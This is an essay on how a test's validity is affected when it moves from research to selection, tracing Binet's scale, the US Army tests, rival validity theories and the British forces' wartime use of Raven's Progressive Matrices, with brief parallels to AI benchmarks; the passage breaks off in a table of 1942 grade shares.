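# From research test to selection tool: how a change of use affects the validity of psychological tests and AI benchmarks

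## Background: what a test score is and how its use can change

A psychological test is a set of questions or tasks that an examiner gives to many people under the same conditions and scores by the same rule. Psychologists use the scores to draw conclusions about traits nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, anxiety or conscientiousness. Researchers develop some tests to find out whether a trait exists and how people differ in it. Employers, armies, schools and prisons sometimes then use such a test to decide whom to recruit, hire or release. After this change of use, the questions may stay the same, but the scores have to support a different conclusion, and evidence for the old conclusion may not support the new one.

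A similar problem arises with artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts during the test.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a university psychologist thinks that people differ in a general ability to find rules in unfamiliar material. She writes 40 puzzles, each a row of shapes with the last one missing. The ability is the construct, the unobserved trait she wants the test to measure. It might be a version of g, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred from the fact that scores on different mental tests tend to correlate. A person's score is the number of puzzles they solve.

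A score can misrepresent the construct in two ways, according to *Validity*, a chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) publishes with two other American bodies. The test may leave out part of the construct. The puzzles, for example, use only shapes, and a person may reason better with words or numbers. The score may also reflect something outside the construct, such as eyesight or long experience with puzzle books.

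The psychologist gives her test to the same volunteers twice and correlates the two sets of scores to see whether it orders people consistently. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative correlation means that people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. The correlation between the two sittings is a measure of the test's reliability. Vernon and Parry (1949), in *Personnel Selection in the British Forces*, wanted more than 0.9 from a good test of adequate length, and certainly no less than 0.75. In this example, her test reaches 0.90.

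She also needs norms, the distribution of scores in a reference group, because a score of 30 out of 40 means little by itself. If 500 volunteers average 24, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 6, a person with 30 has scored higher than about 84 per cent of them. The same score could rank higher or lower in another group, such as people applying for a particular job.

Now suppose a railway company has 200 applicants for 40 places on a signalling course and borrows the test to choose among them. The outcome the company cares about is its criterion. Ideally this would be safe signalling over many years, but the company uses the final examination mark because that is the measure it will have. The substitution matters because people who lack the education for a course may still be able to do the job. Vernon and Parry describe recruits from civilian engineering trades whom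 the British Army could not recommend for the corresponding army trades because they had too little education to learn the theory. In the field, the same men moved into those trades without any training and did the work satisfactorily.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. Unreliable measurement limits how high it can be. Its maximum is the square root of the product of the test's and the criterion's reliabilities, so if both reliabilities are 0.6, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.6. Vernon and Parry note that two instructors' judgments of the same men's efficiency may correlate at only 0.5. If the railway used ratings of that quality as its criterion, the coefficient could not exceed about 0.67 even for a test with a reliability of 0.90, however well the test measured reasoning.

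Forty applicants happen to score 29 or more, so the company makes 29 the cut score and rejects everyone below it. With a reliability of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 6, a typical measurement error is about 1.9 points. An applicant who would average 29 over many sittings will therefore miss the cut in many of them.

A year later, the company compares test scores with examination marks, but it has marks only for the 40 applicants it accepted. These trainees all have high test scores, so differences in score can explain less of the variation in their marks. If scores and marks are normally distributed and their correlation would have been 0.50 among all 200 applicants, it will be about 0.26 among the top fifth. This effect is called range restriction, and it makes a useful test look like a poor one.

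The Royal Navy saw the effect in a new branch for mechanics during the Second World War. Vernon and Parry report that the Navy sent the first 300 men to training with almost no selection, because nobody knew much about the job, then chose the next 300, and a further 500 after them, with increasing care. The correlation between one of the Navy's test scores and course results was 0.69 in the first group, 0.53 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The correlations for all the standard naval tests fell in a similar way. Formulas can estimate what the correlation would have been without selection, but they require exact knowledge of how the selectors chose, and Navy selection officers had considered education, experience and temperament as well as test scores.

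### Two different questions

The psychologist wanted to know whether a general ability to find rules exists and how it varies. She could check whether scores on her puzzles correlate with scores on other reasoning tests or rise through childhood. She did not have to make decisions about individual volunteers, and in a large sample the random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out in the averages. The railway has to decide whom to take, so it needs scores that predict these applicants' marks better than the school records it already holds.

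A test can measure an ability well and still be poor at selecting people. If the puzzles measure reasoning exactly as the psychologist hoped, but success on the signalling course depends mostly on steady attention and prior experience, the validity coefficient among applicants might be 0.10 instead of 0.50. If examination marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, taking the top fifth on the test would then raise the average mark by about 1.4 points over choosing at random. With a coefficient of 0.50, the same puzzles would raise it by about 7 points.

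This is easy to overlook because people assume that a test is relevant if it shares its name with a quality the job requires, a mistake Vernon and Parry call the "naming fallacy". In their example, radar operators plainly need good vision, but nobody had investigated whether the medical officer tested the aspects of vision that operators used at the screen.

The right content for a test may also depend on its use. The APA chapter gives the example of a test that compares school achievement across states. It may properly include topics that some schools neglect, because policymakers want to see those gaps. If one of those schools used the same test to decide which pupils graduate, it would penalise them for not knowing material they were never taught. Job applicants also have far more reason to prepare for a test than volunteers in a study do.

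Even a high validity coefficient, meaning a strong correlation with the criterion, is ordinarily insufficient for an employment test, according to the APA chapter. An employer should also ask whether the criterion is sensible, whether the materials suit the full range of applicants and whether the evidence holds across groups. Theorists dispute whether validity is a property of the test or of its use, but the chapter states that an organisation adopting a test for a purpose its developer did not support must supply the evidence for that purpose, so in the example this responsibility falls to the railway rather than the psychologist.

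### A possible path from research to selection

The railway case suggests how other tests may have come to be used for selection. A researcher builds a test to investigate a theory. An organisation with too many applicants then adopts it, largely because it is available and easy to defend. The test has norms and a published record, and a rejected applicant will find a score harder to dispute than a manager's impression.

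Next the organisation alters the test for mass use. The railway might cut the 40 puzzles to 20, set a time limit and let a clerk supervise a full hall. Any of these changes can affect what the scores mean. Under a tight time limit, speed begins to affect the scores, and the norms from 500 unhurried volunteers no longer apply.

The company can't check the test against outcomes until the first trainees sit their examination. By then it has turned away the people whose results would have been most informative. Vernon and Parry thought it ideal to follow a comparison group that had not gone through selection, but conceded that neither the armed services nor employers could usually afford to train a group in which a large proportion would certainly fail.

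Finally, the puzzles become widely known. Applicants practise, scores rise through the practice effect (the gain from having taken the same or a similar test before), and the organisation looks for a replacement.

This account of how tests pass from one group of users to another is a hypothesis, and real cases can depart from it at any stage. An employer might run a proper trial before adopting a test, or keep a familiar one for decades. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that the British forces used in the Second World War, is an obvious case to compare with the hypothesis. The most influential intelligence test departs from it at the first stage.

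### Binet's scale and the American army tests

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the education of children who could not keep up in ordinary schools. The commission decided that no child should move to a special class without an examination, but it did not decide what the examination should consist of. Vernon and Parry write that the French psychologist Alfred Binet constructed his scale at the request of the Paris education authorities. Binet and Simon's *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), an English translation of their papers, gives a slightly different account. The commission saw its task as administrative, and Binet and the physician Théodore Simon offered the scale as a guide for whoever would have to examine the children. However, Minton (1998), in *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual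 Level*, notes that Binet himself sat on the commission.

Binet and Simon were troubled that doctors disagreed in their diagnoses. They cite a child who arrived at an asylum colony with four certificates, which diagnosed the child as "imbecile", "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate" respectively. (These were medical terms at the time.) In 1905 they responded with a series of thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. The easiest checked whether the child's eyes followed a moving lighted match, and the hardest required the child to explain the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. According to Minton, they tried out many tasks on children from schools, hospitals and asylums, and kept the ones that clearly separated normal children from those whom adults considered backward.

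Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, called the scale "not a theoretical work" and scorned colleagues who invented tests from theory without trying them in schools. He wrote that the scale described a child's present state and offered no prognosis. It ranked children, which was enough for practical purposes, but strictly speaking it did not measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities do not add up as lengths do. He also expected people to adapt to the examination once something depended on it, and warned that parents who wanted a free place in an institution might teach a child to feign mental weakness.

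Still, Binet had a theory of sorts, that judgment was the fundamental faculty in intelligence. Minton traces Binet's choice of complex tasks to an argument in the 1890s against Francis Galton's attempt to measure intelligence by the sharpness of the senses. But the scale's purpose was to place children in classrooms, so the move from research to selection does not always start from a theory.

In 1908 Binet and Simon arranged the tests in their scale by age, placing a test at the six-year level, for instance, if at least 75 per cent of six-year-olds passed it. A child who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American translators called this "mental age", a term that, according to Minton, implied an orderly progression of development that Binet had not intended.

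Henry Goddard, who directed the research laboratory at a New Jersey training school for children with intellectual disabilities, did more than most to spread the scale. In his introduction to the 1916 translation, he admitted that he had first thought it too easy and too simple, but changed his mind when its results agreed with the institution's experience of its children. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a pamphlet on the tests and 88,000 record blanks. The pamphlet condensed a 90-page article into 16 pages, and Goddard blamed it for much of the misunderstanding among the scale's critics.

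Binet's examiner tested one child at a time, which was impractical for an army. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee under the psychologist Robert Yerkes spent two weeks devising group tests, according to *Psychologists Go to War*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Recruits who could read English took a written test, Army Alpha, and the others took a pictorial one, Army Beta. Vernon and Parry put the total at nearly two million recruits, with up to 2,000 tested a day at a single centre. About 30 per cent could barely read English and took Beta. The army still used adaptations of Binet's scale to follow up doubtful cases among the lowest scorers.

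*Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) describes the Army's trial of the tests on nearly 100,000 men in the autumn of 1917. An official inspector reported favourably, and the Secretary of War then extended the examinations to the whole army. Yerkes ran the programme, so he was not a neutral witness, and his short account gives no correlations between scores and later performance.

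His figures do show how the Army used the scores. Of the 600,000 men the psychologists had examined by July 1918, they recommended slightly more than 0.25 per cent for discharge and about 0.5 per cent for labour or special training units, roughly 4,500 men in all. For nearly everyone else, a rating went straight to the camp's personnel officer, who could use it to pick candidates for officer training or to balance the ability of different units. Vernon and Parry remark that the psychologists found it harder to keep the Army from relying too heavily on the scores than to persuade it to use them.

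*Psychological Assessment for Military Selection*, a recent review, credits the tests with raising success in training but not with predicting success in the field, partly because they took no account of the stresses of combat. The review also mentions later doubts about Beta, which relied on American cultural references that many immigrant test-takers did not know. Those men's scores partly reflected how long they had lived in the United States.

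After the war, group testing spread quickly through American schools and universities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, complains of a tendency to identify intelligence with whatever Army Alpha or the Binet-Simon tests measured. The psychologist Carl Brigham put the army scores to yet another use. In *A Study of American Intelligence*, he reanalysed them to compare native-born with foreign-born recruits, then discussed immigration to the United States. In the foreword, dated June 1922, Yerkes warned of "the menace of race deterioration".

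## Theoretical arguments: does validity belong to the test or to its use?

In his book, Carl Brigham drew conclusions about immigration from scores that the US Army had collected to sort recruits. A critic could object that the tests were not valid for that purpose, or that they measured what they had always measured and Brigham reasoned badly from them. These objections differ on whether validity belongs to a test's use or to the test itself, a question psychologists have argued about since at least the 1950s.

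Psychologists of Binet's and Spearman's generation held a simpler view. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they treated validity as a fixed property that one statistic could measure, usually the correlation between the scores and some criterion. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. The railway's puzzles would then have a separate validity for examination marks, for school grades and for every other criterion, and a company that changed the use of a test would only need to calculate a new coefficient.

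### Tests without a criterion

Checking a test against a criterion works when people trust the criterion. It breaks down for a trait such as anxiety, where a psychiatrist's rating may be no better a measure than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the APA committee that introduced the term "construct validity", explained how to validate a test in that case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They granted that an employer may need no theory, because the employer cares only whether the score on a block test predicts something useful, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. But saying what the test measures takes more than showing that it predicts something.

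Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed a psychology examination. As a prediction of sweating, the figure needs no interpretation. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered, such as that X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The anxiety interpretation becomes credible because a theory of anxiety can explain these correlations as well as the near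 absence of any with class or vocational aims.

Cronbach and Meehl called the theory of a construct a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. When a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study, and a researcher can choose which to doubt. Cronbach and Meehl did not extend that freedom to people who use tests in practice. They placed the burden of proof on the test, and until the evidence is in, a user has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions". At best, the scores can suggest something about a person for other evidence to confirm. Another study can correct a researcher's mistaken explanation, but it comes too late for an applicant who has already been rejected.

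Practical users cannot easily do without constructs, though. A test's correlation with sweating in one situation supports predictions only about sweating in that situation. Counsellors, or companies with new training courses, have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has yet correlated the test with anything, so they can rely only on a theory of the trait.

Psychologists can also come to trust a test more than the criterion that first supported it. Binet's scale was first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl observed in 1955 that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would now trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers or held back the child's work.

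They expected construct validity to come in degrees, which researchers could at best place within bounds. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, and creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for creativity's share, which would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

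### Whether the purpose counts

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, took this idea much further. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which restates a theory he published in 1989, defines validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Correlations with a criterion, expert opinion on the content and studies of how people solve the items all contribute to that judgment.

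Messick laid the judgment out as a table with four cells, though he admitted that they overlap. One division separates interpreting a score from using it, and the other separates evidence from consequences. The university psychologist with her 40 puzzles works mostly in the cell for interpretation and evidence, asking whether the puzzles measure reasoning. When the railway adopts them, it needs that evidence too, plus evidence that reasoning is relevant to signalling and that the testing is worth its cost. It also has to consider the values that a label such as "intelligence" carries, and how the testing affects applicants and the company.

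The same feature of a test can be a fault in one use and a strength in another. In one of Messick's examples, a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers score low. The reading demand contaminates the test as a measure of knowledge. But if the test is used only to predict performance on a job that requires both reading and knowledge, the reading demand helps, and Messick counts both sources of variation in scores as valid for that purpose.

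*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much shorter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is then valid for measuring temperature no matter who reads it, or whether anyone does. In a related paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) complain that theorists have neglected what it means for a test to be valid. They separate that question from how anyone could know that a test is valid, how to investigate it, and when and how to use the scores. Much of what Messick includes in validity would fall under those other questions.

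On this definition, a new use cannot by itself make a valid test invalid, but the conditions that come with it can. The railway's decision to reject everyone who scores below 29 does not change how reasoning produces answers. If every applicant has tried to learn the 40 answers by heart, however, differences in score come from differences in memory, and reasoning may no longer cause them. The puzzles would then not measure reasoning among those applicants, even if they had measured it well among volunteers.

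The definitions reflect a disagreement about what must exist for a test to be valid. Spearman's g, for example, summarises a pattern of correlations. Cronbach and Meehl allow constructs that are little more than such summaries, and say that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to exist. On their view, if no single attribute underlies the correlations, perhaps because many separate abilities develop together, then no test is valid for measuring g, even one that predicts examination marks very well. That would matter to a psychologist who studies intelligence, though perhaps not to the railway.

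### One score, from answers to decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane (2013) offers a procedure for judging validity more than a definition of it. He wants whoever proposes an interpretation or use of test scores to write it out as an argument, including every step from a person's answers to the final claim and the assumptions behind each step. Critics can then check whether the argument is complete and its steps plausible. Kane regards an interpretation or use as valid if its proponents state it clearly and have appropriate evidence for it. A claim too vague to check therefore does not meet this standard, even if nobody has shown it to be false.

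Suppose the railway's 40 puzzles are matrices (grids of patterns with one piece missing). An applicant solves 31 of them. The cut score is 29, so the company offers her a place.

The argument begins with scoring. A clerk compares the test-taker's answers with the key and counts 31 correct. Accepting this score means assuming that the key is right, that she had the standard instructions and time, and that nobody helped her. A change of use doesn't affect this step as long as the railway runs the test the way the psychologist did.

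The next step is to infer from her score how she would do on other puzzles like these 40, since nobody is interested in these particular ones. With the norms from the earlier example (an average of 24, a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.90), the best estimate of her average over many equivalent tests is 24 + 0.9 × 7, or about 30.3, with a standard error of about 1.8. Using the test for selection can weaken this inference. If the railway halves the test to 20 puzzles, a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.82. If applicants resemble one another more than the volunteers did, so that their scores have a standard deviation of 4, the reliability of the full test falls to about 0.78, although the typical error in each score stays the same. And if she has practised on these puzzles, her score of 31 is a poor guide to how she would do on new ones.

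The psychologist then wanted to infer a trait, the ability to find rules in unfamiliar material. Her evidence came from volunteers, but applicants may have been coached. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen that applies here. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in school along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only their test-taking.

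The railway also has to predict performance on the signalling course from puzzle scores, which the research never required. If scores correlate with examination marks at 0.50 and marks have a standard deviation of 10, her expected mark is about 5.8 points above the average for all applicants, with a typical error of about 8.7. If the correlation is only 0.10, her expected mark is about 1.2 points above average, with a typical error of almost 10. If the railway estimates the correlation by following up trainees, it doesn't need to claim anything about reasoning. Otherwise it has to argue that the puzzles measure reasoning and that the course depends on reasoning, and both claims have to be true. Either way, it assumes that trainees who get good examination marks will be good signallers.

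The decision is also new. To offer her a place and reject someone who scored 28, the railway has to assume that the difference in expected marks justifies the difference in treatment, that 29 is a sensible cut score, and that turning away some people who would have passed is acceptable. Evidence that the puzzles measure reasoning does not support any of these assumptions, and the puzzles may still measure reasoning even if the cut score turns out to be wasteful or unfair.

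The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of every step. In 1992 Kane published an argument for a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. He addressed seven assumptions but, according to Messick, left the scoring model unexamined. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, and readiness for calculus may not work that way. The applicant's score of 31 involves the same assumption about different kinds of puzzle.

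### Four things that can change

The railway's argument raises four questions that are worth separating whenever a test is put to a new use: what the scores measure, how precisely they measure it, what they predict, and what happens when people act on them. The same questions apply to an AI benchmark that a buyer takes over from researchers. A test may predict well while the decisions people base on it do harm. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describe a school district that uses a readiness test to keep low-scoring children out of kindergarten. Even if the scores correctly predict who will do well there, the screening may not benefit the children, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending.

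The rival accounts give the name "validity" to different parts of this.

| Account | What the scores measure | How precisely | What they predict | What follows from acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Construct validity | Evidence about the construct, for or against | Predictive validity, a separate type | Outside the account |
| Messick | Part of validity | Part of validity | Part of validity | Part of validity |
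| Kane | Part of validity, if the argument claims it | Part of validity, if the argument relies on it | Part of validity, if the argument claims it | Part of validity, if the argument is for a use |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Validity | A separate question | A separate question | A separate question |

Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Suppose the puzzles still measure reasoning among the railway's applicants but do not predict their marks, and the cut score excludes some good signallers. A follower of Borsboom and a follower of Messick could agree on all of this, and neither would advise the company to continue. Borsboom's follower would call the test valid but the railway's use of it foolish, while Messick's would call the use invalid. But whether g exists and who should have to produce the evidence for a new use are questions of substance.

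The railway also cannot work out by argument alone which of the four has changed in its own case. Argument can establish that practice might raise scores without improving reasoning, but somebody has to run an experiment to find out by how many points. It would take follow-up studies to determine whether the coefficient is 0.50 or 0.10. To learn whether selection produces better signallers than the old method of choosing, the company would have to compare the two.

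### Are consequences a matter of validity or of policy?

The last column of the table has caused the most persistent disagreement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, support for what scores mean and support for what people do with them. He thinks the confusion has held back theory and practice. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, had similarly argued in the 1990s that the effects of testing matter but are not part of what validity means.

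The objection is strong. Suppose the railway has excellent evidence that its puzzles measure reasoning, but also finds that it would do better to train more people and test nobody. These findings are hard to combine into one verdict, because the second gives no reason to doubt the first. Managers have to weigh the costs of training and testing, and experts in measurement have no special authority over that decision.

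Messick replied that values had always been part of validity. Words such as "intelligence" and "competence" carry a judgment of worth, and that judgment often prompts people to act on the score. In his view, bad consequences count against the validity of a use only when they arise because the test leaves out part of the construct or picks up something irrelevant. Suppose older applicants win fewer places on the signalling course. If the cause is small print, the puzzles have partly measured eyesight, and the result is evidence against them. If the older applicants really are worse at finding rules in unfamiliar material, Messick would treat the outcome as a problem of social policy.

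With that qualification, Messick and his critics would probably classify most real cases the same way. They would still differ over who is responsible for examining a test's consequences. Making consequences part of validity gives that responsibility to anyone who vouches for the test. If they are treated as policy instead, a psychologist may leave them to the manager, while the manager assumes that a "validated" test has already been checked for them. Cizek's separation is the clearer way to think about a change of use, but it protects applicants only if someone is responsible for defending the use.

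The *Standards* come down between the two camps. They are the joint work of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the APA and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses, and it calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. So far this is close to Messick and Kane. On consequences the *Standards* keep Messick's qualification and apply it to hiring. Different hiring rates for different groups do not by themselves undermine an interpretation, but they do if the cause is, for example, a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy. If applicants resent a personality test as an invasion of privacy, an employer may decide to drop it, but its scores predict performance as well as they did before.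 (Courts have their own rules about what an employer must show.)

AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, describe the 2014 edition's treatment of validity as largely unchanged, apart from a clearer account of consequences. The three organisations announced the committee preparing a new edition in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). At the annual meetings of AERA and NCME in April 2026, the committee was still inviting comments on its proposals, which include major changes to the chapters on applications such as workplace testing. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to cover technology-based testing, machine learning and AI. NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents the 2014 text.

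## The historical record: how Raven's matrices became a recruiting test

John C. Raven (1902–1970), an English psychologist, was a real counterpart to the psychologist with her 40 puzzles. He became friends with Charles Spearman while studying in London, and soon after he graduated, the friendship led to a job with the geneticist Lionel Penrose. Penrose was investigating how much heredity and environment each contributed to "mental deficiency", then the term for intellectual disability. Raven built his test for this kind of research. Five years after he and Penrose first described it, the British forces were giving it to recruits.

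### A test for a study of families

Schools in East Anglia had identified some pupils as mentally deficient, and Raven had to test the children's parents and siblings. He used the Stanford-Binet, an American revision of Binet's scale, and found it cumbersome. He often worked in noisy homes and workplaces, where friends and parents were anxious to help. He also thought the results were impossible to interpret, because the scale combined so many things in one score.

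Raven wanted a replacement that was based on a theory and easy to give and mark. Spearman had distinguished two components of g, eductive ability (making sense of unfamiliar material by working out relations that nobody has pointed out) and reproductive ability (storing and recalling what one has learned). Raven developed the Progressive Matrices to test eductive ability and a vocabulary test, later called the Mill Hill scale, to test reproductive ability. He and Penrose published a preliminary account of the new tests in 1936, and the Matrices came out in 1938. The painter Henry Collins drew the items for publication, according to Raven's son, also John Raven, in *I grew up with “Scotland’s greatest psychologist”*.

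The standard test has 60 items in five sets of 12, lettered A to E. Each set starts easy and gets harder, so the early items give some practice in the reasoning that the later ones need. Raven wanted the order of difficulty to be the same for people at every level of ability. To check this, he plotted how the proportion of people who solved each item rose with their total score, and he looked for items to modify or reject. If the order holds, people with a total of 30 have mostly solved the same items, so the total means roughly the same thing for all of them.

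### One item, step by step

Each item shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the person chooses the right piece from six to eight printed underneath. In an invented item of this type, every cell of the pattern contains a shape with one or more lines inside it.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Circle, 1 line | Square, 2 lines | Triangle, 3 lines |
| Middle row | Square, 3 lines | Triangle, 1 line | Circle, 2 lines |
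| Bottom row | Triangle, 2 lines | Circle, 3 lines | Missing |

The top row has a circle, a square and a triangle, and the middle row has the same three in a different order. The bottom row already has a triangle and a circle, so the missing shape must be a square. Each complete row also has one cell with one line, one with two and one with three. The bottom row already has cells with two and three lines, so the square must contain one line. The right-hand column gives the same answer, since it also lacks a square and a single line.

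Spearman called finding the rule the eduction of relations, and using it to work out the missing figure the eduction of correlates. Some of the wrong answers would be meant for people who apply only one of the two rules. For example, a square with two lines satisfies the rule for shapes but breaks the rule for lines. A circle with two lines, which copies the figure just above the gap, might attract someone who looks for a resemblance without thinking of a rule.

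Solving the item takes no reading and no school knowledge beyond counting to three. A person who guessed all 60 answers would still get between 7 and 10 right on average, because each item has six to eight choices.

### Why the services chose it in 1941

Vernon and Parry report that the Army Council had already agreed in 1939 to an experiment with another test, which took 20 minutes and covered verbal reasoning and mechanical comprehension. Regimental officers, most of them unskilled in testing, gave it to men in training units and listed the low scorers. Army psychiatrists occasionally saw these lists. The experiment achieved very little because the Army had no effective way to move men to another branch or discharge them.

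Many Navy recruiters tested volunteers with their own spelling or arithmetic questions. These recruiters were usually pensioned petty officers with no training in interviewing. Vernon and Parry repeat a story about one who was shocked that a volunteer spelled Egypt with a J and told him he was "illegible for the Navy".

By 1941 the Army and the Navy urgently needed a better way to select men. An official enquiry had found many highly skilled soldiers in semi-skilled or unskilled jobs, and the Navy's training schools were complaining about the men they received. G. R. Hargreaves, an Army psychiatrist, had tried the Progressive Matrices on members of the Royal Army Medical Corps, and Vernon and Parry call the results promising. Early in 1941 he helped the psychologist Alec Rodger with a new scheme for selecting soldiers. He also influenced General Sir Ronald Adam, who became Adjutant-General,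 the officer responsible for the Army's personnel. Adam put a good deal of energy into the scheme.

A committee of four psychologists then recommended an intelligence test at recruiting centres, at the same time as the medical examination. It also wanted a fuller psychological examination before the Army assigned a man to any branch. The Army set up a directorate for selection in July 1941, and the Navy set up its own psychological department the same year. Both services adopted the Progressive Matrices as their main intelligence test, as did the Auxiliary Territorial Service (A.T.S.), the women's branch of the Army.

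They did this largely "to ward off criticisms of the educational bias in verbal tests", according to Vernon and Parry. Senior officers often found the usual verbal questions artificial. Some objected that university psychologists had written such tests for schoolchildren, and that the tests did not suit adults who had long since given up paper-and-pencil work. The psychologists needed these officers' goodwill. The criticism also had some basis, since analyses of the Army's own verbal intelligence test showed that it measured education as well as g.

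Puzzles without words were a reasonable answer to that criticism, which was about what the scores measured. But the services also needed to know what the scores would predict, and Vernon and Parry knew of no published evidence on the vocational value of non-verbal tests of g. They later concluded that the forces had wanted education as well as intelligence, so leaving out words may have made the matrices less useful, even though it made them easier to defend.

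Most of this account comes from one book, written after the war by two people who had taken part. One of them had devised selection tests for the Navy by December 1940. They published with the permission of the Admiralty, the Army Council and the Air Council, and they thank Rodger, whose scheme they describe, for his comments on the manuscript. The book is a good source for procedures and numbers, and it is probably most believable where it is unflattering, as when they call the matrices "somewhat disappointing" for vocational purposes.

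The book is a weaker source for motives. Vernon and Parry gave the reason for the choice in 1949, when they already knew how the test had performed, and they do not describe any discussion in which somebody preferred the matrices to an alternative. They also do not say how many men were in Hargreaves's trial or what he counted as success. The railway in the earlier example adopted its puzzles because they were available and easy to defend. The services seem to have had a similar reason, but they also had a trial of some kind first, though readers cannot tell from the book how good it was.

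### What mass testing changed

The services gave ordinary recruits only one of Raven's pair of tests, the matrices, so a recruit's score at the recruiting centre reflected, at least in theory, eductive ability alone. They used the other, the Mill Hill vocabulary test, with officer candidates.

They also usually stopped the test after 20 minutes to make it easier to administer. That allows an average of 20 seconds an item, so a careful person who could solve 50 items without a limit may not reach them all. The limit did have the advantage of spreading out able people's scores. When the Army experimented with 40 minutes, Vernon and Parry note, scores tended to be so high that the brighter recruits had little room to improve at a second attempt. Vernon and Parry nevertheless thought the test more valuable without a limit, when used by an experienced clinical psychologist who could interpret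 a person's failures on particular items.

There were far too few psychologists for that. At its peak the Army's directorate had 19 psychologists and about 700 non-commissioned officers. Many of the sergeants who gave the tests were teachers or university graduates, but they had only two or three weeks' training in what the tests were and how to give and score them. The Navy relied on recruiting assistants from the Women's Royal Naval Service, who had a fortnight's training in interviewing, testing and record-keeping. The Navy's psychologists tried to make each method as simple and foolproof as they could before handing it over.

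The matrices, a printed test of patterns, suited this arrangement well because testers had to explain the task and keep time but did not have to read out the questions. Tests that depended on the examiner's voice caused much more trouble. In one spelling test that Vernon and Parry describe, five testers dictated the word "plumbline" to comparable groups of about 130 recruits. The share who spelled it correctly ranged from 34 to 51 per cent, probably because some testers pronounced the word more clearly than others.

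The services then converted scores into five selection grades. Grade 1 was meant for the top 10 per cent of people, grade 2 for the next 20, grade 3 for the middle 40, grade 4 for the next 20 and grade 5 for the bottom 10. Grades were easy to explain to officers and made results on different tests comparable. But recruiting centres recorded only the grade, so they lost the differences in score within each grade. On the Army's scale, men who solved 29 and 39 items both got grade 3, while a man who solved 40 got grade 2.

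The grade also hid how a person had reached the total. Raven regarded a score as unreliable if the results on the five sets formed an irregular pattern, such as a low score on an easy set and a high score on a harder one. Losing this information may not have mattered much to the services in practice, since Vernon and Parry found no evidence that men with irregular patterns were more neurotic than others or different in any other way.

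The norms were a more serious problem. When the Navy introduced the test, most of its recruits happened to be 30 or older, and the psychologists set the grades to divide those men into the intended shares. Later recruits were mostly 18-year-olds, who do better on this kind of puzzle. The psychologists could not readily change the norms, which Vernon and Parry call "extremely faulty" for the younger men. Vernon and Parry's figures for 1942 show how far the grades had moved from the intended shares. The figures cover about 100,000 Army recruits, a similar number of accepted naval candidates and the A.T.S. intake for the year, all graded on the Army's norms, which differed from those of the other two services by a point or two.

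| Grade | Items solved | Intended share (%) | Army recruits (%) | Accepted naval candidates (%) | A.T.S. intake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 or more | 10 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 40–45 | 20 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
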